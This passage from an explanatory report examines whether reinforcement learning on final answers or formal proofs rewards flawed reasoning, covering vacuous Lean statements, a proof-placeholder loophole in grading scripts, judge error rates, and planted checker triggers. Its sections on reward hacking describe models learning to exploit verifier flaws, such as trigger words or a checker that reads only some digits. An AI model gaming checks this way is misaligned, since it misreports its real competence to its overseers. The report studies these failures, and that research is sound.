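A logical error in formalising a famous open problem can also make it trivial to prove. Goldbach's conjecture, open since the eighteenth century, is that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone formalises this as "there are numbers p and q such that, if both are prime, then n = p + q." Choosing 4 for both p and q makes the condition false and the whole statement true, so the proof takes one line. The correct version replaces the implication with "and", requiring that p and q are prime *and* that n = p + q.

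Faults of this kind occur in the benchmarks researchers use. Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) audited five Lean benchmarks and, as Gupta and Joshi report, made 4,833 findings. Some were vacuous statements, like the one about x, or loopholes in the software that runs the proofs, both of which raise scores. Others were unprovable statements, which lower scores. According to Xin, the auditors used programs to scan whole collections of statements and also proposed a classification of the faults.

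The auditors mechanically proved 398 of the findings. The total number of findings is not a count of broken problems, since one statement can presumably have several faults and the other findings have no such proof. The audit covers benchmarks, so it doesn't show how often a model in training earns its reward from a vacuous statement.

Even when a statement is correct, the software around the proof checker can have loopholes. For example, Lean lets authors put a placeholder where a proof is missing so that they can work on the rest of the file first. Lean issues a warning for the placeholder, not an error, so a marking script that checks only for errors would give full credit to a file with the placeholder in place of the entire proof. The kernel is working correctly in this case, because Lean records that the result depends on an unproved assumption, but the script doesn't check that record.

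A vacuous statement, whose assumptions contradict each other, affects training most when only a few rollouts find the contradiction, because GRPO then reinforces those rollouts strongly. The update favours looking for contradictions in the assumptions. This is a legitimate mathematical technique, but if the training set contains enough faulty statements, the model could learn to use it instead of solving the intended problems.

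The risk is greater when a model also writes the formal statement, because rewarding any proof that Lean accepts favours translations that are easy to prove, whether or not they are accurate. Even without that incentive, translation introduces errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates a model's answer into Lean and then tries to prove it, with a precision of 84.5%. About 15% of the answers it accepted were therefore wrong despite having a proof that Lean had checked, probably because the formal statement didn't match the question. Even so, when the answer that most rollouts agreed on had to pass this check, models trained on the result did about as well as models trained with the true answers.

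People can catch many of these errors by reading the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. They also have to check the definitions the statement uses and, as the example with ℕ shows, know how Lean interprets familiar symbols.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its paper

A formal proof can also establish the right statement without matching the argument that people read. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems concerns solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released what it said was a solution to this problem, with a paper and a proof in Lean.

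Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the paper, in a study published on October 6. The newspaper describes the problem as unlikely to be fatal. Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

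If Hansen is right about the code, the theorem is true despite the mismatch. The paper's argument may also be sound, but Lean checked a different proof and would have accepted it even if the paper's argument had a gap. OpenAI's explanation is compatible with this, since one of the two proofs could be correct and the other wrong.

The difference matters to mathematicians because they want to know why the result holds, and they have been trying to follow the published working since September. Many would have trusted the paper more because Lean had checked a proof of the same result. At a Royal Society meeting on October 29, Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said that AI laboratories were doing only one part of the job. To connect the paper to the certificate, someone would have to match the paper's definitions and lemmas one by one to those in the code. The kernel can't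 do this because it doesn't take the paper as input.

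## How often do correct answers rest on flawed reasoning?

Formal proof checkers can't check ordinary written solutions, so people or judge models have to read the working to find out how many correct answers rest on flawed reasoning. For *ProcessBench*, one of the larger human checks, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution.

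The table puts their results beside other measurements. Every rate is a share of the solutions with correct answers, not of all solutions.

| Study | Model | Problems | Grader | What counts as a flaw | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 12 Qwen and Llama models | GSM8K | Experts | An error, or a gap that affects validity | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
| | | MATH | | | 94 of 500 (18.8%) |
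| | | OlympiadBench | | | 161 of 500 (32.2%) |
| | | Omni-MATH | | | 259 of 500 (51.8%) |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO's training problems | Qwen3-32B | Any logically invalid step | 20–40% of correct rollouts |
| Mang and colleagues | Their 4-billion-parameter model, trained on outcomes | AIME, AMC, MATH500, OlympiadBench | People | Six types of flaw, or any other | 152 of 403 (37.7%) |
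| Mang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 32 selected problems | People | The same | 4 of 29 (13.8%) |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | | 8 of 27 (29.6%) |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | | | | 11 of 26 (42.3%) |
| | o4-mini | | | | 12 of 25 (48.0%) |
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79 hard physics questions | People | Any false step, even if corrected | 24 of 154 (15.6%) |

The study found 152 flawed solutions but assigned only 131 error-type labels. Either the two counts cover different solutions or some flawed solutions never got a label.

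The ProcessBench percentages also depend on which solutions were kept after grading. Three experts graded each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues dropped about 30% of all solutions because no three experts gave the same result. The dropped solutions probably included many flawed ones, because experts had to name the same step to agree that a solution was flawed, which is harder than agreeing that nothing is wrong. If 30% of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers were also dropped, the flawed share before dropping could be anywhere from 36%, if all the dropped solutions were sound, to 66%, if all were flawed.

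Researchers also disagree on whether harmless errors and skipped steps count as flaws. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs its judge to count both. Rates in different rows of the table can therefore differ even if the models reason equally well.

### Why the share rises with difficulty

Within ProcessBench, which uses the same graders and rules throughout, the share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning rises from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found the same trend when people checked correct answers from a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on the same four collections of problems. Ding and colleagues found that flawed reasoning was most common on problems the model rarely solved.

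Very little of the rise is explained by harder problems needing longer solutions, which give a model more chances to make a mistake. The GSM8K solutions averaged about five steps and the Omni-MATH solutions about eight. If each step were equally likely to contain a flaw in both, the GSM8K rate of 3.5% would imply about 5.5% on Omni-MATH.

A better explanation is that sound solutions become rare on hard problems, while correct answers from flawed reasoning don't. Suppose that sound reasoning always reaches the right answer and flawed reasoning reaches it 5% of the time, however hard the problem is. On an easy problem, where 90% of attempts are sound, flawed attempts produce about 0.6% of the correct answers. On a hard problem, where only 5% of attempts are sound, they produce about 49%.

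If this explanation is right, flawed reasoning should account for a larger share of correct answers in weaker models than in stronger ones on the same problems, yet Zheng and colleagues report that none of their twelve models stood out. This may be because a weak model's correct answers come mostly from the easier problems in each set.

If the explanation is right, a flawed share applies only to a particular model on a particular set of problems. Current models would probably have a lower share on Omni-MATH than 2024 models did, but their share could be just as high as before on problems they rarely solve.

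### Leading models on 32 selected problems

The high rates in the table for GPT-5 and the three other leading models aren't base rates for competition mathematics, because Mang and colleagues selected the problems in a way that makes flaws more likely. They had their small model attempt each problem 32 times and kept the problem only if the model got the right answer at least once and people found a flaw in every solution that reached it. The results do show that stronger models can also reach right answers to these problems through flawed reasoning.

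Each model also gave only one response per problem. The 95% interval is about 5% to 31% for GPT-5 and about 30% to 67% for o4-mini. The gap between them is probably real, although o4-mini's tendency to leave out steps may account for some of it. The data aren't enough to reliably rank models with closer rates.

Some of the flaws are also debatable. In one problem, rectangles ABCD and EFGH have D, E, C and F on one line and A, D, H and G on one circle. The task is to find CE given BC = 16, AB = 107, FG = 17 and EF = 184. The annotators counted it as a flaw that all four models overlooked the possible orders of the points on the line.

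With the points in the listed order D, E, C, F and the rectangles on opposite sides of the line, CE is 104. The order E, F, D, C also satisfies the conditions, and then CE is 294. A solver who considers only the listed order therefore skips a case that changes the answer. But many readers would take the listed order as part of the question, in which case the solver has skipped nothing. Not counting this problem as flawed would lower GPT-5's share from 4 of 29 to 3 of 29.

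### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Graders miss some flaws and report others that aren't there. When most solutions are sound, the false reports can easily outnumber the misses.

Suppose a grader is right about 90% of flawed solutions and 90% of sound ones, and 25 of 100 solutions are flawed. The grader flags 22.5 of the flawed ones on average and 7.5 of the 75 sound ones. The observed rate is 30%, although the true rate is 25%. To work backwards, let q be the share that the grader flags, c the share of flawed solutions it catches and w the share of sound solutions it wrongly flags:

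true share = (q − w) / (c − w)

The corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.25. This grader would flag 10% of solutions even if none had a flaw, so it is nearly useless for measuring a rate of 2% or 3%.

The study by Mang and colleagues is a good test of the correction because people and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same 859 correct answers. These came from two versions of the small model, one trained on outcomes and the other trained with a reward for sound reasoning. People found 304 of the solutions flawed. Gemini flagged 295 of those (97%), but also 93 of the 555 that people considered sound (17%).

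| Problem set | Correct answers | Flagged by Gemini | Gemini's rate after correction | Flawed according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 316 | 29.7% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 50.7% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 51.7% | 43.5% | 45.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 57.6% | 50.9% | 52.5% |

The correction uses Gemini's overall error rates and brings each figure to within about two percentage points of the human one. This test slightly overstates the correction's accuracy, because the error rates came from the same solutions. On MATH500, where flaws are rarest, Gemini's rate was more than double the human rate, and over half of its flags were wrong.

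People judged 24% of the solutions Gemini flagged to be sound. Mang and colleagues say that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations, but the 98.1% precision they cite is the share of solutions Gemini accepted that were sound.

Smaller models can be much harsher judges. Ding and colleagues tested several on a benchmark drawn from the correct answers in ProcessBench, and found that many overemphasised trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct flagged 97.9% of the flawed solutions, but only 69.4% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. If the benchmark has the same mix of flawed and sound solutions as ProcessBench, this judge wrongly flagged about 19% of the sound ones. At that rate, a study using it would report flawed reasoning in about a fifth of solutions even if all of them were sound.

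Qwen3-32B, which produced the 20–40% estimates in the first table, did better. It caught 90.8% of the flawed solutions, and 85.1% of its flags were correct, so under the same assumption it wrongly flagged about 7% of the sound ones. Correcting for both kinds of error lowers 20% to about 15% and 40% to about 39%. The correction is larger at the low end because false flags make up more of the observed rate there.

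A small human check on a different model gave results consistent with this judge's. Ding and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward, and Qwen3-32B flagged 15.5% of its correct answers on the 2024 AIME. People who read 20 of those correct answers found four flawed, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 42%.

The correction depends on accurate error rates, which are measured on particular solutions and can change when the problems get harder or the solutions get longer. The correction also treats human verdicts as true, although people disagree about flaws too.

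### The gap between pass@k and verified pass@k

A flawed share describes correct responses taken one at a time, but under pass@k a single lucky response among hundreds can count as a solved problem. On one problem, let s be the chance that a response is correct and sound, and f the chance that it is correct but flawed. Then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s − f)^k

verified pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Suppose that on half of a benchmark's problems, a model reaches the correct answer by sound reasoning 20% of the time and by flawed reasoning 5% of the time. On the other half, it never gives a sound solution but reaches the correct answer by flawed reasoning 2% of the time.

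| Attempts | Pass@k | Verified pass@k | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 10.0% | 3.5 |
| 8 | 52.5% | 41.6% | 10.9 |
| 64 | 86.3% | 50.0% | 36.3 |
| 1,024 | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0 |

The model is the same in every row, and so is the flawed share of its correct responses, 26%. But as k grows, flawed responses stop affecting the gap on problems that the model can also solve soundly, because it eventually produces a sound solution. On the other problems, more attempts only make a lucky answer more likely. For very large k, the gap equals the share of problems that the model gets right only by flawed reasoning. Pass@1,024 is therefore a much weaker indicator than pass@1 of how many problems the model can solve soundly.

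Mang and colleagues found much the same pattern in the small outcome-trained model. Its verified score on the 2024 AIME levelled off at around 64 attempts, while its ordinary score kept rising. At 1,024 attempts the gap was 31.2 points, or about nine of the 30 problems. According to Gemini's grading, the model reached the right answers to those problems only through flawed reasoning.

Judge errors affect a verified score and a flawed share differently. For a verified score at large k, wrongly rejecting sound solutions does little harm because one accepted solution is enough, but wrongly accepting flawed solutions does more. If the model reaches the answer by flawed reasoning 2% of the time, 1,024 attempts include about 20 flawed correct responses. A judge that accepts 3% of flawed solutions, as Gemini did in the human comparison, would accept at least one of the 20 about 46% of the time if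 its mistakes were independent. They probably aren't, since similar solutions tend to get similar verdicts. Still, at k = 1,024 a verified score is more likely to be too high than too low.

Wang and colleagues compared pass@k with methods that generate many responses but submit only one. Some choose the response that a reward model scores highest, or the answer with the highest total score across responses. Others use the scores to guide a step-by-step search. Human grading of responses to MATH, AIME and Omni-MATH problems showed that flawed reasoning inflated pass@k more than it inflated the other methods' results. That makes sense, because a flawed response counts under those methods only if they select it. But none of the methods made flawed solutions noticeably less common.

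Selection can't remove flaws that the scorer misses. Zhang and colleagues tested process reward models on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a correct answer but a faulty step. Averaged over the four problem sets, models from other groups identified the faulty step in 10% to 28% of cases, while the two models Zhang's group released identified it in 54% and 58%. Four of the models from other groups gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses, which suggests that they were mostly scoring the answer.

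Finding the exact step where a solution goes wrong is harder than noticing that the solution is flawed. In the test by Ding and colleagues, models only had to flag flawed solutions, and the larger of Zhang's two models flagged 91% of them. A developer who wants to discard flawed solutions doesn't need the exact step, so the lower figures for finding it somewhat understate how useful these models could be.

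### Proof problems and newer models

Proof problems offer another way to measure unsound reasoning, because the question already contains the conclusion. A model asked to prove that n² + n is always even can't earn anything by guessing that it is. Any attempt can end at the right conclusion, so the share of attempts that fail is what a flawed share would be if the answer were free. (Some failures are proofs that the model never finished.)

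Kong and colleagues also had the eleven models they tested as judges write proofs for 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Each model wrote four proofs per problem.

| Model | Undergraduate proofs accepted | Doctoral proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 40.0% |
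| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.5% | 17.8% |

Even the best model failed on more than a third of the undergraduate proofs. But Kong and colleagues had removed problems whose proofs a judge model consistently accepted, so a typical undergraduate exam would probably be easier. They also report much higher scores on HMMT, a contest that marks only answers, and on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs. Having to write proofs therefore can't entirely explain why scores were lower on the undergraduate problems than on HMMT.

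Kong and colleagues graded these proofs with a model trained on about 2,000 expert annotations, plus repaired proofs as extra examples of valid work. They ran it eight times on each proof and passed the proof only if all eight runs accepted it. If runs were independent, eight runs would catch 99.6% of the flaws that a single run detects half the time, but a grader that wrongly rejects 3% of sound proofs in a single run would reject about 22% of them over eight. Runs of the same model are far from independent, so both effects are smaller, but the design still favours rejection.

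The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues comes closer to measuring the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning, since it examines correct answers by three models released in 2026. But it doesn't cover competition mathematics, and some of the shortcuts that Ren and colleagues found in GPT-5.5's correct answers are valid. Newer models clearly still produce flawed reasoning, but neither study shows how common it is in their correct answers to competition problems.

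### Rates for the separate routes

A single figure for the share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning combines several ways of reaching a correct answer, and most of the studies behind the first table can't separate them. The available figures for each way have different denominators.

| Route to the reward | Closest available figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Guess or other shortcut | 8.2–44.1%, depending on the model | Correct answers in mathematics, physics and chemistry |
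| Errors that cancel | No rate | |
| Errors or false remarks that leave the answer intact | 14 of 154 (9%) | Correct answers in physics |
| Recalled answer with working written around it | No rate | |
| Wrong answer accepted by a rule-based checker | At most about 1% | Accepted answers in one comparison |
| Wrong answer accepted by a judge model | Almost none to nearly all | Accepted responses, depending on whether training has collapsed |
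| Formal proof of a faulty statement | No rate in training | |

These figures can't be added up. Some categories overlap, since a solution can both guess a formula and contain an error that doesn't matter. Wrong answers that a checker accepts belong to a different total because they aren't correct answers. The table has no row for formatting or length because they change the reward without necessarily making the reasoning worse.

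Guessing is the easiest source of unsound correct answers to estimate, at least for multiple-choice questions. The 32-billion-parameter model that Ding and colleagues trained on outcomes answered 51.0% of GPQA's four-option science questions correctly. If it either knew an answer or picked an option at random, about 32% of its correct answers would be guesses. Qwen3-32B flagged the reasoning behind 45.7% of the correct answers as flawed, and people found flaws in 10 of 20. On the AIME, where random guessing almost never works, people found flaws in 5 of 40 correct answers from the 2024 and 2025 contests. The samples are small, but flaws were more common on GPQA, as we would expect if some answers were guesses.

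Among the routes to a correct answer, recall is the hardest to measure. Counting miracle steps (unsupported jumps in the reasoning) doesn't show how common recall is, because such jumps can also come from guesses. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning leaves out every remembered answer accompanied by valid working.

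## Does training on final answers reduce flawed reasoning or entrench it?

The share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning, measured at one point in training, doesn't show whether training is raising or lowering that share. Rewarding final answers could do either, because it reinforces flawed solutions that reach the right answer but penalizes those that don't. Flawed reasoning usually leads to wrong answers more often than sound reasoning does.

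### Why an outcome reward can favour sound reasoning

The proof by Wen and colleagues that GRPO favours valid reasoning on average needs only a little algebra. Suppose a share p of the rollouts for a problem reason soundly. Sound rollouts reach the right answer with probability a, and flawed ones with probability b. The average reward in a large group is then

pa + (1 − p)b

Sound rollouts earn a on average and flawed ones earn b. Subtracting the group average from each gives

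sound rollouts: (1 − p)(a − b)

flawed rollouts: −p(a − b)

If a is greater than b, the average reward is higher for sound rollouts than for the whole group, and lower for flawed ones. With a = 0.9, b = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the group average is 0.6, so sound rollouts average 0.3 above it and flawed ones 0.3 below. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, about 0.49, gives average advantages of +0.61 and −0.61.

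Training penalizes flawed rollouts more heavily as they become rarer. If 90% of the rollouts are sound, the group's average reward is 0.84, and the average advantage of a flawed rollout falls to about −1.47.

Training on final answers doesn't favour sound reasoning over flawed reasoning when the flawed reasoning reaches the right answer at least as often. For example, extrapolating from a few small cases might correctly answer 95% of some family of counting problems, while a full derivation, which has more steps that can go wrong, might correctly answer only 85%. Training on those problems would favour extrapolation. This is plausible because the shortcut solutions that judges flagged in Claude Opus 4.7's work were at least as likely to be right as its other solutions.

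Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a base model's biases and false beliefs can appear in solutions with correct final answers, and that training may then reinforce them. They suspect that this explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read, but they don't test this. Their theorem also covers only the training problems, so it doesn't guarantee that the improvement carries over to new ones.

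### Gains in verified pass@k

To test whether it carries over, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of the same model trained with the DAPO recipe on about 17,000 problems. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked the reasoning in each solution three times.

Measured by ordinary pass@k, training seemed to do little except help the model reach a correct answer in fewer attempts. As k grew, the untrained model matched the trained one and sometimes outscored it. Yue and colleagues had seen this pattern in many models in 2025, and proposed that RLVR only helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

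The trained model had a clearly higher verified pass@k than the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 contest, which appeared after the base model's training cutoff.

One of the untrained model's solutions is an example of what the verified score leaves out. The problem asks for the greatest number that is less than BD² for every rhombus ABCD whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square, wrote d for the length of BD, and put the point (d/2, d/2) on the hyperbola. This gave the correct answer, d² = 480. But that point is d/√2 from the origin, while half a diagonal is only d/2 long. A correctly placed square would have given 960, so the false assumption and the misplaced point cancelled out.

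The gains were smaller on MATH-500 and the AMC, where the untrained model could already solve or recall most problems given enough attempts, and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers. Wen and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions before reinforcement learning. In mathematics, they found no clear gap at large k between the model before and after reinforcement learning, even by the verified score. They suspect that the model had already mastered most of what an outcome reward could teach it.

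### Sound reasoning during training

Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training run and calculated, for each training problem, the share of right answers that had sound reasoning. This share started to rise within the first 20 steps and kept rising on average. It rose both for problems that the untrained model had solved at least once in 64 attempts and for those it had never solved.

The improvement was slow, however, and incomplete. After 400 steps, almost every rollout reached the right answer on most of the problems the model had fully learned, but the median share of right answers with sound reasoning was only about 70%. When all eight answers in a group were right, every rollout had an advantage of zero, so the reward could not correct the remaining flawed reasoning.

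Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on solutions from different stages of the run. Copies trained on later solutions were more accurate on the AIME, even when the judge had found errors in those solutions. A copy trained on the final solutions roughly matched the model that produced them. This suggests that the late flawed solutions contained a good deal of useful reasoning, though the comparison between stages measured only accuracy.

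Wen and colleagues offer a less favorable interpretation of the rising share, that the model learned to write solutions in which their judge can't find errors. The judge didn't supply the reward, so the model had no direct incentive to fool it. But the judge's errors could still change as the style of the solutions changed, and people checked only some of its verdicts.

### A flawed share that did not fall

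Ding and colleagues got a more discouraging result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's problems with an outcome reward and used Qwen3-32B to find flawed reasoning in the rollouts that reached correct answers. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of these rollouts with flawed reasoning stayed close to 30%. At that rate, if accuracy rose from, say, 40% to 70%, the number of flawed solutions rewarded would rise from 12 to 21 per 100 rollouts.

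A constant share is surprising because Ding and colleagues also found fewer flaws on problems that a model solves more often. If that relation held over time, the flawed share should have fallen as accuracy rose.

They conclude that flawed solutions help a model early on, when it can't yet produce sound ones, and hold it back later. In a trial run that penalized flawed solutions, the model improved more slowly at first but reached a higher accuracy on the AIME, which fits this account.

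### How both results can hold

The theorem is compatible with the constant flawed share because it predicts that sound reasoning will make up a growing share of all rollouts, while Ding and colleagues measured the share of correct rollouts with flawed reasoning.

Suppose we have 100 rollouts with the same values as before, a = 0.9, b = 0.3 and p = 0.5, and training doubles the weight of every kind of response that earns the reward and leaves the others unchanged.

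| Kind of rollout | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 45 | 90 |
| Flawed, right answer | 15 | 30 |
| Sound, wrong answer | 5 | 5 |
| Flawed, wrong answer | 35 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 75% |
| Sound share of all rollouts | 50% | 59% |
| Flawed share of right answers | 25% | 25% |

Sound reasoning becomes more common, as the theorem predicts, because most of the wrong answers that become rarer come from flawed reasoning. But sound and flawed solutions with right answers get the same reward, so the ratio between them doesn't change. If this continued until every answer was right, a quarter of the solutions would still be flawed, and the reward would no longer push the model to correct them.

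Wen and colleagues expect b, the success rate of flawed reasoning, to fall during training. In this example it rises from 0.30 to 0.46, because training keeps only the flawed solutions that reach the correct answer.

This reconciliation is an inference from how GRPO assigns rewards, and neither group tested it. It also doesn't fully describe the run by Wen and colleagues, in which the share of right answers reached by sound reasoning rose. That share probably rose because a sound method helps on many problems, while a lucky error may help on only one, so training on varied problems reinforces the sound method more often.

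A changing mix of problems may also have hidden an improvement in the run by Ding and colleagues. Suppose a model starts with 50 right answers on easy problems, 24% of them reached by flawed reasoning, and 10 on hard problems, 60% of them flawed. The overall flawed share is 18 out of 60, or 30%. Later it has 80 right answers on easy problems, 15% of them flawed, and 40 on hard ones, still 60% flawed. The overall share is 36 out of 120, again 30%, even though the model's reasoning on easy problems has improved. Wen and colleagues reduce this distortion by calculating the share separately for each problem.

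The two runs also used different models and different judges, which may explain part of the difference between their results. Together they suggest that outcome rewards make sound reasoning more common but do not reliably remove flaws from solutions that already reach the correct answer.

### When the checker errs at random

All of this assumes that the checker marks every answer correctly. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, analyse a checker that makes random mistakes. A right answer earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-reject rate, and a wrong answer earns an average reward equal to the false-accept rate. The difference between them is

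J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, a right answer receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one receives 0.1, so J is 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the 0.1 that both kinds of answer receive. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average reward gap that drives learning is therefore 70% of what it would be with a perfect checker.

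The advantage of sound reasoning shrinks by the same factor. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, sound rollouts earn 0.73 on average and flawed ones 0.31, a gap of 0.42 instead of 0.60. As long as J is positive, random errors therefore weaken the preference for sound reasoning but do not reverse it. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero wrong answers earn more on average than correct ones.

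In some experiments, models still learned despite many random errors in the rewards. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were accurate. Some of that improvement may have been easy to learn, since a starting score of 4.8% suggests that the model often failed to give a readable answer. When the rewards for half of the questions were flipped, J was zero and the model learned nothing.

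Other models are less tolerant of flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the experimenters flipped 30% of the questions, even though J was 0.4. Slower learning can also become a lasting loss if training ends after a fixed number of passes through the data, or if a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. In a study with both conditions, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

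The harm from reward errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups or single rollouts. In an experiment on programming tasks, flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best reward within 2 points of a run without errors, while flipping those of 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This may be because GRPO compares rollouts within each group. If all eight rollouts are correct and the checker rejects all of them, every advantage is zero and the error does no harm. If it rejects only one, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65.

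Training results can differ at the same J, depending on whether most errors are false accepts or false rejects. In another programming experiment with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Wrong reference answers can do more harm than random errors if they match the model's own mistakes, because training then rewards the model each time it repeats them. A random wrong reference will rarely match any rollout. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that built references from a model's wrong answers. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

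### Errors that the model can trigger

Random checker errors largely average out because they don't depend on what the model writes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira and colleagues, 2026) studies systematic errors, in which the checker consistently gives the wrong reward to responses with a certain property. Depending on their type, these errors can delay learning, halt it at a lower accuracy or make it collapse.

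Gupta and Joshi planted flaws of this kind in an arithmetic checker. They report the results for two of the triggers that made the checker accept a wrong answer.

| What triggered a false accept | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% |
| Opening with "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Containing "python" | 0.6% |

According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss of accuracy depends on the product of how large an advantage the trigger gives a response and how often the model uses the trigger before training. The trigger that worked only half the time gave too small an advantage for the model to exploit it.

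If a model solves 60% of its problems, for example, a response that relies only on such a trigger earns an average reward of 0.5, less than the model earns by solving the problems. The model also has to write a trigger before training can reinforce it. If one response in 1,000 contains the trigger, only about 0.8% of groups of eight responses will include one that does.

A high J at the start of training doesn't show that the checker will remain reliable. Suppose one wrong response in 1,000 contains a trigger that reliably makes the checker accept it, and the checker makes no other errors. J is then 0.999. If the model learns to include the trigger in every response, the same checker accepts every wrong answer and J falls to zero.

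The run with "Certainly" may have levelled off instead of collapsing because a model can open with that word and still solve the problem. Once every response opens with it, every reward is 1 and learning stops, but the reward does not train the model out of the mathematical ability it already has.

Flawed methods also vary in how often they give the right answer. Extrapolating from small cases works on many contest problems, so it resembles a reliable trigger. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 correctly gives 1/4, but cancelling digits this way fails on nearly every other fraction. If the comparison holds, training on varied problems should eliminate methods that work only by coincidence and keep shortcuts that usually work. A model could then make fewer obvious errors while relying more on unproved patterns.

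### When the reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues derive a general condition for training to raise the reward while making the model less correct. They assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct response along with some wrong ones. If it accepts a share A of all responses, and a share q of the accepted ones are wrong, then

correctness = A(1 − q)

Suppose A rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The average reward has increased by 0.2, but correctness has fallen from 0.40 to 0.35. At any moment, correctness is falling if

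A × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of A)

Two forces determine whether q grows. Moya and colleagues call the first "hack bias". It comes from the accepted errors themselves, which contribute more to the update as they become more common, so it always favours them. The second, "leakage", arises because a model uses the same parameters for all its responses. A change that makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones may also make accepted errors more likely than correct responses. Leakage can also reduce q.

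In the simplest case, a model has one adjustable score for each of three kinds of response: correct, wrongly accepted and rejected. The condition for q to grow then becomes q > 1/2, so whichever kind of accepted response is more common displaces the other.

When the responses share parameters, accepted errors can come to dominate from a smaller starting share than they would otherwise need. Moya and colleagues simulated a simple policy with different starting shares. When errors began as 10% of accepted responses, correctness rose with the reward. At 30% correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

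They also tested a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on a task of replacing digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint that had those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experimenters had made the exploit easy to find by supplying the hint and by first fine-tuning the model on examples, 30% of which were wrong answers that the checker accepted.

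The same mathematics applies to flawed reasoning if "correct" means a right answer with sound reasoning and q is the flawed share of right answers. In the three-score case, a share of 30% should fall during training, because sound solutions are the larger group. Ding and colleagues observed a constant 30%, which might mean that leakage was helping flawed reasoning, although a changing mix of problems could have the same effect. Moya and colleagues didn't measure leakage between sound and flawed reasoning, and their analysis assumes smooth, exact updates that real training only approximates.

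### Why random rewards raised a benchmark score

Accuracy can also rise when the reward contains no information about the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. J is zero for random rewards, so the analysis of random errors predicts no learning.

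But Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. There are three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of each token. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while a token at 0.9 can't reach the limit because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to write, even when the rewards are random. They argue that this model already tends to reason in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems.

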